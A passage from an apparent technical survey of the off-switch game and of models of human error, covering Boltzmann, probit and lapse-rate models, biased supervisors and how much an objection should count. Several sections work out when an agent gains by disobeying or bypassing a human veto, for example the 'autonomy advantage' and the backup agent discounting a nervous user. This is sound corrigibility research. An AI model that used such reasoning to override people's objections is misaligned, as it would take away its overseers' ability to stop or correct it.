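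The autonomy advantage is the extra reward a robot can expect to earn compared with one that follows every order. A robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage. If it updates its beliefs correctly and picks the action with the highest expected reward, its advantage is never negative, because it can always obey and disobeys only when it expects another action to be better.

Milli and colleagues also proved that full obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. If the person is infallible, the robot can rule out every reward hypothesis under which any of her orders, including the latest, was not the best one. The latest order is then best under all the remaining hypotheses, so the robot has no reason to disobey it. If she is fallible, a robot that watches her for long enough learns her values well enough to recognise her mistakes, and from then on following mistaken orders leaves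 her worse off than disobeying them would. This result applies to a long series of orders. On a single occasion, a robot that is sufficiently unsure should obey someone who errs quite often, as the thresholds in the Gaussian example show.

At a higher temperature, people err more, so the robot eventually gains more by acting on its own judgement. However, their orders are also noisier evidence of what they want, so the robot learns more slowly. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots supervised by more erratic humans converged to a larger autonomy advantage but took longer to reach it. The robots became less obedient over time, until they followed only correct orders.

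This argument is valid under its assumptions, but those assumptions favor the robot. The theorem compares expected rewards when the robot has a correct model of the human's errors and a prior that includes her true values. Milli and colleagues call their own analysis naive on this point and warn that the autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret", for instance when the robot's model leaves out a feature that the human cares about. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now.

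### What artificial uncertainty costs

Since an uncertain robot is more willing to wait, a designer might make it less certain than its evidence warrants. In the worked case with β = 1, the robot waits when σ exceeds √2, about 1.41. The designer could make it wait by setting σ to 1.5 instead of 0.5.

If 0.5 was the right value, the human now gets 0.77 on average instead of 1, because she stops many good actions. Her veto also prevents some harmful ones, but these are rare and mild by assumption, and preventing them is worth only about 0.002.

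The calculation changes a lot if the robot may be badly wrong. Suppose there is some chance that the mean of its belief should have been −1 instead of 1. In that case, acting alone would lose 1 on average, while waiting would lose only 0.23, because even a person with a β of 1 usually stops actions this harmful. Waiting is the better policy if the probability of such a mistake is above 23%. A robot that has these doubts should include them in its belief, and its extra uncertainty would then no longer be artificial.

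Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated how a robot's uncertainty affects the value it produces, using a game in which a designer builds the robot for unknown customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of what an action is worth to her, and the designer can make the robot treat the estimate as noisier than it is. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value. Value fell faster when the robot had to choose among four or eight actions instead of one, because a robot that ignores good information also chooses worse actions to propose. They concluded that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

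### Changing the model of human error

Later papers kept the three moves but changed the model of the human. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that game theory assumes rational players, and a Boltzmann human is not rational. They replaced her with a rational player whose utility function is random. She has her true preferences with some probability and the exact opposite preferences otherwise, so each mistake becomes a correct choice under the reversed preferences.

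Their version allows any distribution of beliefs and reduces the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those cases. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities of a good and a bad action, e₊ and e₋ their average values, and r₊ and r₋ her chances of choosing correctly. Acting beats waiting if

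p₊ (1 − r₊) e₊ > p₋ r₋ |e₋|

The left side is the value lost to mistaken stops, and the right side is the harm that justified stops prevent. Separating r₊ from r₋ is useful because a nervous supervisor may catch nearly every bad action and also stop many good ones.

Under the inequality, the error rate the robot tolerates depends on when the human makes mistakes. With the earlier belief, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot will wait for a human who errs at the same rate whatever the stakes only if that rate is below 0.42%. The limit is 2.3% for a Boltzmann human, because most of her mistakes concern actions that hardly matter.

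For the same reason, five numbers are not enough to describe a Boltzmann human, although Wängberg and colleagues say their result covers any human policy that depends on U. The inequality multiplies her average error rate by the average value of a good action, but the good actions she stops tend to be worth less than average. At β = 8, acting and waiting tie in the exact calculation, while the inequality puts acting ahead by 0.014. A robot that relied on the inequality would therefore bypass some people whose veto it should keep.

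Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, also used a human who chooses correctly with a fixed probability p. To recover the original game, they averaged the Boltzmann curve over the robot's belief and used the result as p, so the human's errors no longer depend on the stakes. In their main results, a defending agent faces an adversary, as in network security, and can ask a human what to do. If p is 1, the agent asks whenever it has any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs. If p is 0.5, asking is never better than acting alone, and if p is 0, the agent never asks.

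The pattern can reverse with two autonomous agents. Dable-Heath and colleagues found that when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases an agent became more inclined to accept supervision as the human became less rational. What each agent gains from supervision depends on what the other will do, so the human's reliability alone no longer determines whether an agent accepts it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, identify conditions under which a whole group of agents becomes incorrigible, meaning it no longer allows human oversight.

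### Learning from the person who holds the switch

The original game gives the robot a belief about U but doesn't model where that belief comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. The human first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function and the uncertainty of that estimate, then decides whether to act, do nothing or ask. The human sees each option's value with Gaussian noise added, which makes her a probit chooser instead of a Boltzmann one.

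The main result still holds after this change. Asking a rational human is always optimal for an uncertain robot. If the human is fallible, asking is optimal only when the robot is uncertain, and not always then. But the human's noise now affects the robot's decision in two ways. A noisier human's veto is less useful to the robot, but her earlier choices also leave it less sure of what she wants, which makes it more willing to ask. The original game doesn't show this second effect because its σ is fixed.

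Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network would, never deferred to the human. Robots that kept even an approximate measure of their uncertainty sometimes deferred. In the off-switch game, keeping only a single best estimate corresponds to setting σ to zero, so no finite β is high enough to preserve the veto.

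If communication has a cost, a robot with no uncertainty bypasses even a perfectly rational human, because asking her can't improve the decision. Even a small cost can lead an uncertain robot to do the same. In the worked case, waiting for a rational human was better by only 0.004, so the robot would act alone if interrupting her cost 0.01.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In all these versions the human knows what the action is worth to her and errs only in choosing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, made her perfectly rational but gave her and the robot different information. In their example, a robot has a piece of code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is of the legacy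 or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four combinations of version and code type is 1. Under the best policy, the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which raises the average to 7/4.

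The identity from the original game explains why. With legacy code, the human stops the robot only on version 1.0, where the code would have worked and earned 3. The robot knows this, so her objection would strengthen its belief that it should go ahead. She has made no error of reasoning, and her β is infinite, so a robot can bypass a veto even when the human's temperature is zero, if it has reason to think her objection is mistaken.

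Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always wait for the human's decision without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the robot wait less, even though a better-informed human might be expected to have a more secure veto. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waited when she could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the full number, the best policy was to run one type of code without asking. In some games with limited communication, letting the robot send one more message had the same effect, changing it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

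In these examples the payoff still rises when the robot waits less, so the results are alarming only if the payoff leaves out something people care about, which Garber and colleagues warn it may. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task, and proves that an agent built this way accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game.

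### Asking again

In the off-switch game, the robot can't ask whether the human is sure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot that has a different objective but also models people as prone to error, in one version with the Boltzmann rule. This robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys a command, in case the command was a mistake.

The backup agent could use the same approach. At a βu of 2, it would bypass a veto that took effect after a single stop. But three independent objections would lead it to accept the stop, so it would have no reason to bypass a veto that took effect only after the user had confirmed her decision twice. This works only if she checks the folder again each time, because an agent that expects her merely to repeat herself has the same incentive to bypass her as before.

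## Which human mistakes does the Boltzmann model fail to describe?

In the Boltzmann model, each error is an independent random draw that becomes less likely as the stakes rise, so the model can't describe a mistake that a person keeps repeating. People also err in consistent directions, treat near-identical options as one, and overlook options that an agent assumes they considered. Each of these habits changes how much weight the agent should give to a person's objection.

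### Errors that lean in one direction

People tend to overvalue the near future, overestimate their chances and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such biases to see how they affect an agent that learns from behaviour. They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation s to someone who plans perfectly:

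V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The planner picks the action a with the best total of immediate reward r and future value V(s′), averaged over the situations s′ that might follow. The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different kinds of flawed planner:

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise: the planner sometimes picks a worse action |
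| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, or an illusion of control over chance events |
| The reward r | Loss aversion |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring about the most intense moment and neglecting duration |
| The discount factor γ | Myopia |

Chan and colleagues used simulations because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a volunteer or observe the volunteer's true reward. In 20 small random environments, a simulated person acted on one of 64 possible reward functions, and the agent had to work out which one.

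An agent that treated a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 10 did much worse than an agent with the correct model. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. A uniform prior over all 64 rewards gives the true one a probability of 1.6%, and an agent that confidently misreads the behaviour can lower that probability further.

In one of their examples, a myopic person in a grid world walks to a small reward close by, because she looks only four steps ahead and a second reward lies beyond that. An agent that assumes Boltzmann errors concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger than the near one. Lowering β would make the agent less sure of this conclusion but wouldn't point it towards the right one.

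### Why a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about her values than a perfectly rational one if the agent has the right model of the bias. In the random environments, every bias they tried except loss aversion improved the agent's inference at some strength.

A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap in traffic whichever reward function she had, so the agent learned almost nothing from watching her. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. Watching this second driver removed about half of the agent's initial uncertainty about the reward function (0.70 of 1.39, in natural-log units).

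Boltzmann noise can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational person always allows a good action, whether it is worth 1 unit or 3. A person with a β of 1 allows the 1-unit action 73% of the time and the 3-unit action 95%, so an agent that watches her long enough can learn how much each is worth to her. Chan and colleagues proved that this advantage can be arbitrarily large, though their proof assumes that the agent knows her exact choice probabilities, which it can't learn from a single objection.

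The backup agent could easily misread a myopic user. Suppose deleting the folder slows her computer for a while, a loss of 1 unit now. A good deletion also brings her 2 units later, while a bad one brings nothing more. The totals are +1 and −1, so at a β of 2 the Boltzmann model gives an objection the familiar Bayes factor of 7.4. But a user who thinks only about the slowdown sees a loss of 1 in both cases and says stop 88% of the time whether the deletion is good or bad. Her objection is no evidence of whether she needs the folder, so the correct Bayes factor is 1. An agent with the right model would stay 99% confident that the deletion was good, but it could learn that she minds the slowdown and offer to delete the folder overnight.

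Nobody has a complete model of human bias, but Chan and colleagues found that an approximate one is often good enough. In many of their simulations, an agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. An agent that mistook one form of myopia for another also did better.

### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they match.

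Hong and colleagues also give a worst case for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet leads the agent to a badly wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. They do this by changing the model's predictions only in a tiny interval around each observed action. The intervals are so narrow that the change hardly affects the overall divergence, but the agent's inference depends entirely on what happens inside them.

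Real people are unlikely to be irrational at exactly the points where an agent is looking. Hong and colleagues therefore also proved a more favourable result for behaviour that changes smoothly with the reward:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of the person's choices respond to changes in the reward. The result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it can't become attractive again as that reward grows further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many natural biases satisfied the condition in experiments, but a simple navigation problem violates it.

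The guarantee can be very loose. For myopia, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a formula that depends on the person's real discount factor γ and the one the model assumes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a real γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ of 0.99, the bound is 360. Even a model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to the action a person always takes would have a divergence of only about 14.

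The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the agent's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the inferred reward improved. But they pooled the ten players into one imitated policy, so the test is weak evidence about differences between individuals.

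These findings are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. Treating a strongly myopic person as a Boltzmann chooser is a large modelling error, and under the favourable theorem such errors can still cause large errors in the reward.

An objection is a harder case than a landing, because people rarely object to good actions and a measure of average accuracy gives rare events little weight. Suppose a model predicts that a user will stop a good deletion once in 10,000 times, but she actually does so once in 100. The divergence is only 0.04, yet the model puts the Bayes factor of her objection near 10,000 instead of 100. If an agent was 99.9% confident that the deletion was good, her objection would lower its confidence to 9%, when the correct figure is 91%. The agent here gives the objection too much weight, and it would give too little if the two error rates were swapped.

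### Ten copies of the same option

Luce's axiom of constant odds, which the Boltzmann rule satisfies, predicts badly when a new option is nearly a copy of an old one. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in a 1960 review of Luce's book. The usual version of his example is about a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route, the axiom implies that she is equally likely to choose each of the three options, so the probability that she drives falls from a half to a third. But a new colour of bus would hardly affect how often she drives.

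*RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a person choosing between the messages "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option shouldn't make her less likely to choose "dog", but the preference models used to train language models imply that it does. The paper warns that this can create incentives to generate undesirable messages. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses near-copies in preference data using a principle from voting theory, that adding a clone of a candidate shouldn't change the result of an election.

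For an objection, the number of copies can matter as much as β. Let the agent count m equivalent ways to stop a deletion and n equivalent ways to let it go ahead. With equal stakes, the Bayes factor is

K = (m + n exp(βu)) / (m + n exp(−βu))

At a βu of 2, an agent that starts 99% confident would draw these conclusions from one objection:

| Ways to stop | Ways to go ahead | Bayes factor | Probability that the deletion is good |
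|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 | 98% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 93% |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 86% |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 76% |

If the user thinks of her choice as "stop or don't stop", the middle row is correct no matter how many buttons the screen shows. A designer who adds more stop buttons to make the agent easier to interrupt could cause it to give each interruption less weight.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a repair for robots, whose possible paths form a continuum full of near-copies. Their model divides the weight of each path by the number of similar paths around it:

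p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all the paths ξ′ the person could have chosen, and s measures how similar each is to ξ in the features that matter, such as distance from an obstacle. Similarity falls off along a bell curve whose width the method estimates from the paths. Ten identical ways to stop each get a tenth of the usual weight, so together they count as one option and the Bayes factor returns to 7.4. Without this reweighting, a robot learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from one that resembles few.

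Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to test the idea. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 had the same choice plus two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the repaired model predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the repaired model's. The result is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but with so few people it is only weak evidence that the repaired model is exactly right.

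The repaired model doesn't always do better than the Boltzmann model. In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated person followed that model. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to show a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug. They then checked whether the robot's inferences stayed similar when the demonstrations were compared with different random samples of alternative paths. In a task that involved keeping the mug away from a laptop, the repaired model was more consistent when the robot had one demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations.

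A defender of the Boltzmann model could also say that the designer should group the options before applying the rule. Treating every kind of stop as one option and every kind of permission as the other gives the middle row of the table without a new formula. But extra copies of an option should sometimes count. If the user's mistakes are slips of the mouse, ten stop buttons cause more accidental stops than one, so each stop is weaker evidence.

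### Options the person never had

Grouping the options correctly doesn't help if the agent is wrong about which ones the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

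They simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path she had available, and the robot inferred her reward using a different set of paths. Freedman and colleagues then measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. The typical mistake was harmless, with a median regret of zero, but the averages and worst cases varied widely:

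| Could the person choose the best path? | Paths the robot assumed | Mean regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of hers and some others | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| No | All of hers and some others | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| No | Some of hers and some others | 2.1 | 24.7 |

In the last row, the path the person chose could be the worst one on the robot's list. One simulated person had only two paths to choose from, both bad, and took the longer one because it crossed slightly less lava. The robot's list lacked her other path but contained paths that were shorter and crossed less lava than the one she chose. The robot therefore concluded that she wanted long paths through lava, when she actually wanted short paths that avoided it.

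Something similar could happen to the backup agent. Suppose it offers the user two buttons, "delete now" and "delete tonight", and she wants to keep the folder but can't see how to say so. She picks "delete tonight". If the agent assumes she could also have chosen to keep the folder, at a βu of 2 it multiplies the odds that the deletion is good by 4.4. Her choice of time should have left those odds unchanged, because she had no way to object.

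An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a real objection. Suppose the folder contains one important file and a lot of junk. The user says stop because she doesn't know that she could exclude the file. An agent that thinks she knew will reason that she would have excluded it if only one file mattered. With gains and losses of 1 unit and a β of 2, it will treat her stop as evidence that she needs the whole folder, with a Bayes factor of 6.7. But she is equally likely to say stop whether she needs the whole folder or only one file. This mistake at least makes the agent more cautious.

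Freedman and colleagues proved that some of an agent's errors about which options a person had cancel out on average. Expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from the actual options as from the agent's list, and the agent is as likely to list too many options as to make the reverse error. That symmetry seems unlikely for software, because designers know every feature and are more likely to overestimate what users notice than to underestimate it.

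Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which reduces the chance that the person's choice is the worst on the list. For objections, this advice makes the problem of copies worse. An agent that lists every possible way and moment to say stop is unlikely to leave out the one the person used, but under the plain Boltzmann rule the long list pushes the Bayes factor towards 1. The agent therefore needs a long list in which similar entries count as one. Freedman and colleagues also note that if the person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can easily detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

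### Recent tests with real people

Most of the earlier evidence comes from simulations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed real corrections in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each of 60 participants supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest.

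People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and were more prone to correct the competent one needlessly. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and would interrupt the incompetent one when they didn't need to. Fatigue may explain part of this, since the incompetent robot needed correcting in 48 of the 64 attempts and the competent one in only 16.

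Changing β can't reproduce this pattern. In the two-option rule, a lower β makes both needless stops and missed stops more common, but here needless stops were more common with one robot and missed stops with the other. People seem to have changed how bad the robot's behaviour had to be before they stepped in. If this holds more widely, silence towards an incompetent agent is weak evidence of approval, and an objection to it is stronger evidence than a fixed β implies.

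Training data for language models usually records which of two answers a person preferred, not how much better she thought it was. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the difference from how often people choose each answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this confuses how often people prefer an improvement with how much it matters. If 95% of people prefer an answer with a typo removed, and 95% prefer one with a dangerous drug dose corrected, the model assigns both corrections the same value. The paper reports that the model's assumption failed in its experiments and that the inferred values poorly predicted the ratings people gave directly. By the same reasoning, people may object to a fault often because it is easy to see, not because it is serious.

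A Boltzmann model fitted to several people's choices can also treat their disagreement as error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists disagreement and cyclic preferences among the ways in which real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, and cites a proof that comparisons between pairs of answers can't reveal which types of people made them. Suppose that 70% of users want old backups deleted, 30% want them kept, and none of them ever makes a mistake. An agent that pools their choices and fits one Boltzmann model will conclude that users want deletion but err 30% of the time. When someone from the minority objects, the agent gives her objection a Bayes factor of only 2.3, although she is completely reliable about what she wants.

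### The case for keeping the model

Despite these failures, the Boltzmann model is practical because it needs only a reward for each option and one number for the person. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same rule can handle demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and stops. Competing models need more information, such as which bias a person has or which options she regards as similar. Hong and colleagues note that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from behaviour and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

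Some of the model's failures may also come from the values that researchers put into it. Early work on learning from comparisons assumed that people judge a short clip of behaviour by adding up the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a clip's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, predicts people's choices better. The model can still take the Boltzmann form, with regret in place of summed reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also keeps this form but lets β vary between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be.

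Another approach is to change people's behaviour to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interface designs that encourage people to state preferences the way an algorithm assumes. This may work for paid annotators comparing clips, but it is less promising for someone who grabs a robot arm in alarm.

The model can also be useful for prediction. In a user study for *MILE* (2025), people watched a real robot and could take over at any time. The paper's model was better at predicting when they would take over than the two methods it was compared with. Wang and colleagues, in their work on correction timing, point out that this model assumes Boltzmann-rational actions, but its evaluation didn't check whether people decide that way. A model can predict most interventions well and still misjudge how often people stop a robot that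 is doing the right thing.

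## How much would an objection count under other models of human error?

An objection is strong evidence only if the person rarely stops a good action, and models that agree about everyday choices can disagree enormously about how rare that is. Suppose she is equally likely to err about good and bad actions, and errs with probability e. The Bayes factor of her objection is then

K = (1 − e) / e

In the Boltzmann model, e is 1 / (1 + exp(βu)). Other models of human error give other rates.

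One of the simplest models uses a lapse rate. The person always picks the better option, except in a fixed share of cases, when she answers at random, perhaps because she clicked the wrong button or wasn't looking. At a lapse rate of 10%, half of her random answers are right, so she errs 5% of the time whatever the stakes.

In a probit model, the noise in a person's judgement is Gaussian. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.702, as in the off-switch calculation, the probit curve stays within one percentage point of the Boltzmann curve for β = 1.

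The table applies these models to the backup agent, which starts 99% confident that the deletion is good and faces equal stakes. The figures are original calculations from the models' formulas, not findings from the cited papers or measurements of real people.

| Model of the person | Bayes factor at u = 1 | Bayes factor at u = 10 | Deletion good after one objection, u = 1 | Deletion good after one objection, u = 10 |
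|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 97% | 0.4% |
| Gaussian noise (probit) | 2.6 | 470 million | 97% | 0.00002% |
| 10% lapse rate, no other errors | 19 | 19 | 84% | 84% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, plus a 1% lapse rate | 2.7 | 197 | 97% | 33% |
| Known bias: stops 80% of good actions and 99% of bad ones | 1.2 | 1.2 | 98.8% | 98.8% |

### Why the models part at high stakes

At low stakes, the Boltzmann and Gaussian models predict almost the same error rate, 27% and 28%. When ten times as much is at stake, the person wrongly stops a good action once in 22,000 times under the Boltzmann model and once in 470 million under the Gaussian one. The Bayes factor for an objection depends on how rare such mistakes are, so the two models give a high-stakes objection very different weights.

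In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of an objection's Bayes factor grows in proportion to the stakes. With Gaussian noise, it grows roughly with the square of the stakes, because the tails of a bell curve thin out faster and faster. With a pure lapse rate, it stays constant. An objection from someone whose only errors are lapses therefore counts for more than a Boltzmann chooser's when less than about 3 units are at stake, and for less above that.

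Even the figure of 470 million depends heavily on the exact standard deviation. If the designer sets it to about 1.62, so that the two models agree exactly at u = 1, the Gaussian factor at u = 10 rises to 2.8 billion. That gives a high-stakes objection six times the weight, though the change would be very hard to detect in everyday choices.

A small lapse rate makes an objection count for much less when the stakes are high. Adding a 1% lapse rate to the Boltzmann model raises the error rate at u = 1 only from 26.9% to 27.1%, but it cuts the Bayes factor at u = 10 from 22,000 to 197. With a lapse rate of ε, an objection's Bayes factor can't exceed (2 − ε)/ε. If the stakes are equal, one objection can then change the agent's decision only if the agent initially gave a probability of more than ε/2 to being wrong. At a lapse rate of 10%, an agent that is more than 95% confident it is right will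 carry on after a single objection, however large those equal stakes are.

Some lapse rate seems necessary, because people misclick and mishear even when the stakes are high, and one slip in 470 million decisions is not believable. But a constant lapse rate is also extreme, because people often check twice before a decision that matters. The truth probably lies between these models, so at u = 10 the weight of an objection could be anywhere from 19 to the hundreds of millions.

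Wängberg and colleagues argue that any kind of irrationality comes down to a probability of choosing the worse option. That probability is enough for a single decision, but an agent can't infer from it how the probability will change when the next decision matters more, and the models in the table differ on this.

### A user who objects too readily

The person in the last row of the table is nervous. She stops 99% of bad deletions but also 80% of good ones, so her objection has a Bayes factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.2. Her silence is much more informative, because she lets 20% of good deletions go ahead but only 1% of bad ones. If she is paying attention and says nothing, the odds that the deletion is good rise by a factor of 20.

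A bias of this kind moves evidence from one answer to the other. Write s₊ for the probability that she stops a good action and s₋ for the probability that she stops a bad one. The Bayes factors of her objection and her silence multiply to

(s₋ / s₊) × (1 − s₊) / (1 − s₋)

The factor for an objection multiplied by the factor for silence is the ratio of the user's odds of stopping a bad action to her odds of stopping a good one. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with a constant urge to object added to it, the urge cancels out and leaves exp(2βu). For the nervous user the product is about 25, the same as for an unbiased Boltzmann chooser with βu = 1.6, whose objection and silence would each have a factor of 5.

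If an agent modeled the nervous user's errors with a temperature alone and watched her respond to equal numbers of good and bad deletions, it would see her err 40.5% of the time. It would then fit a very high temperature and give her objections a Bayes factor of about 1.5. An agent with the correct, more detailed model would give them a factor of 1.2. A more accurate model of a person can thus lead an agent to discount her objections even more than a high temperature would.

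Fitting a temperature to a person's choices can also give a worse result. If 99 out of 100 proposed deletions are good, she chooses the worse option 79% of the time, and the best-fitting β is negative. An agent using that β would treat her objection as a reason to go ahead.

Her veto is also less secure when the agent knows about the bias. In the off-switch game, the backup agent expects to lose 0.11u by waiting for an unbiased user with a βu of 2. It expects to lose 0.78u by waiting for the nervous user, because she would block most of the good deletions. So it has a strong incentive to bypass her, even though she would catch 99 out of 100 bad ones.

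This model needs two error rates instead of one, and the rate for good actions matters more. If the user actually stops only 8% of good deletions, the Bayes factor of her objection is about 12 instead of 1.2. The table also assumes that her nervousness doesn't fade as the stakes rise. If her urge to object were worth a fixed amount of reward, it would matter much less at u = 10.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

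The regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* keeps the Boltzmann curve but applies it to the regret of a clip of behaviour instead of its summed reward. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

V is the value of a situation to someone who acts perfectly from then on.

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, but the clip ends just before it would crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Adding up the reward within each clip favours the first car, which has lost nothing yet. Regret favours the second because it takes into account where each car ends up.

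People often press stop before any harm is done, as in the first car's situation. Suppose the backup agent deletes folders by moving them to a holding area and erasing them a week later, and the user objects during the move. She has lost nothing yet, even if she needs the folder. An agent that scores only the move, by its summed reward, would therefore predict the same chance of an objection whether or not she needs the folder, giving a Bayes factor of 1. An agent that uses regret includes the coming loss through V(end), and at β = 1 and u = 1 the factor is again 2.7.

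If an agent already counts each option's consequences to the end, using the regret model makes no difference. The starting value cancels out when "stop" and "allow" begin from the same situation, so the regret model reduces to the ordinary one. It gives grave mistakes the same probability because it keeps the Boltzmann tail.

Regret also changes what an objection means when luck is involved. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning w or losing 10, and a safe option is worth nothing. Someone who judges outcomes and never errs prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so an agent can't learn from her preferences whether the gamble was worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble whenever w is above 10, even in a clip where it lost. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, an agent can learn from such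 a person which behaviour is best, at any temperature. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers an algorithm that assumes people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. The algorithm learns how far each action falls short of the best one and wrongly treats that shortfall as the reward.

The evidence for regret comes from an online study in which people compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid. After excluding participants who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average log loss, where lower is better and a 50/50 guess scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which means they gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 54% and 57% respectively. Regret predicted the preferences better, but only modestly.

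The model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The paper acknowledges that this is less likely when they have little expertise. Nobody in the study pressed a stop button. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that summed reward is still appealing because it makes rewards simpler to learn.

### Stops that build up

The hazard model of Baur and colleagues was designed for stops. At each moment τ, the chance that a supervisor who has not yet intervened does so is

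h = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵗ′ Δₜ′), with t = τ

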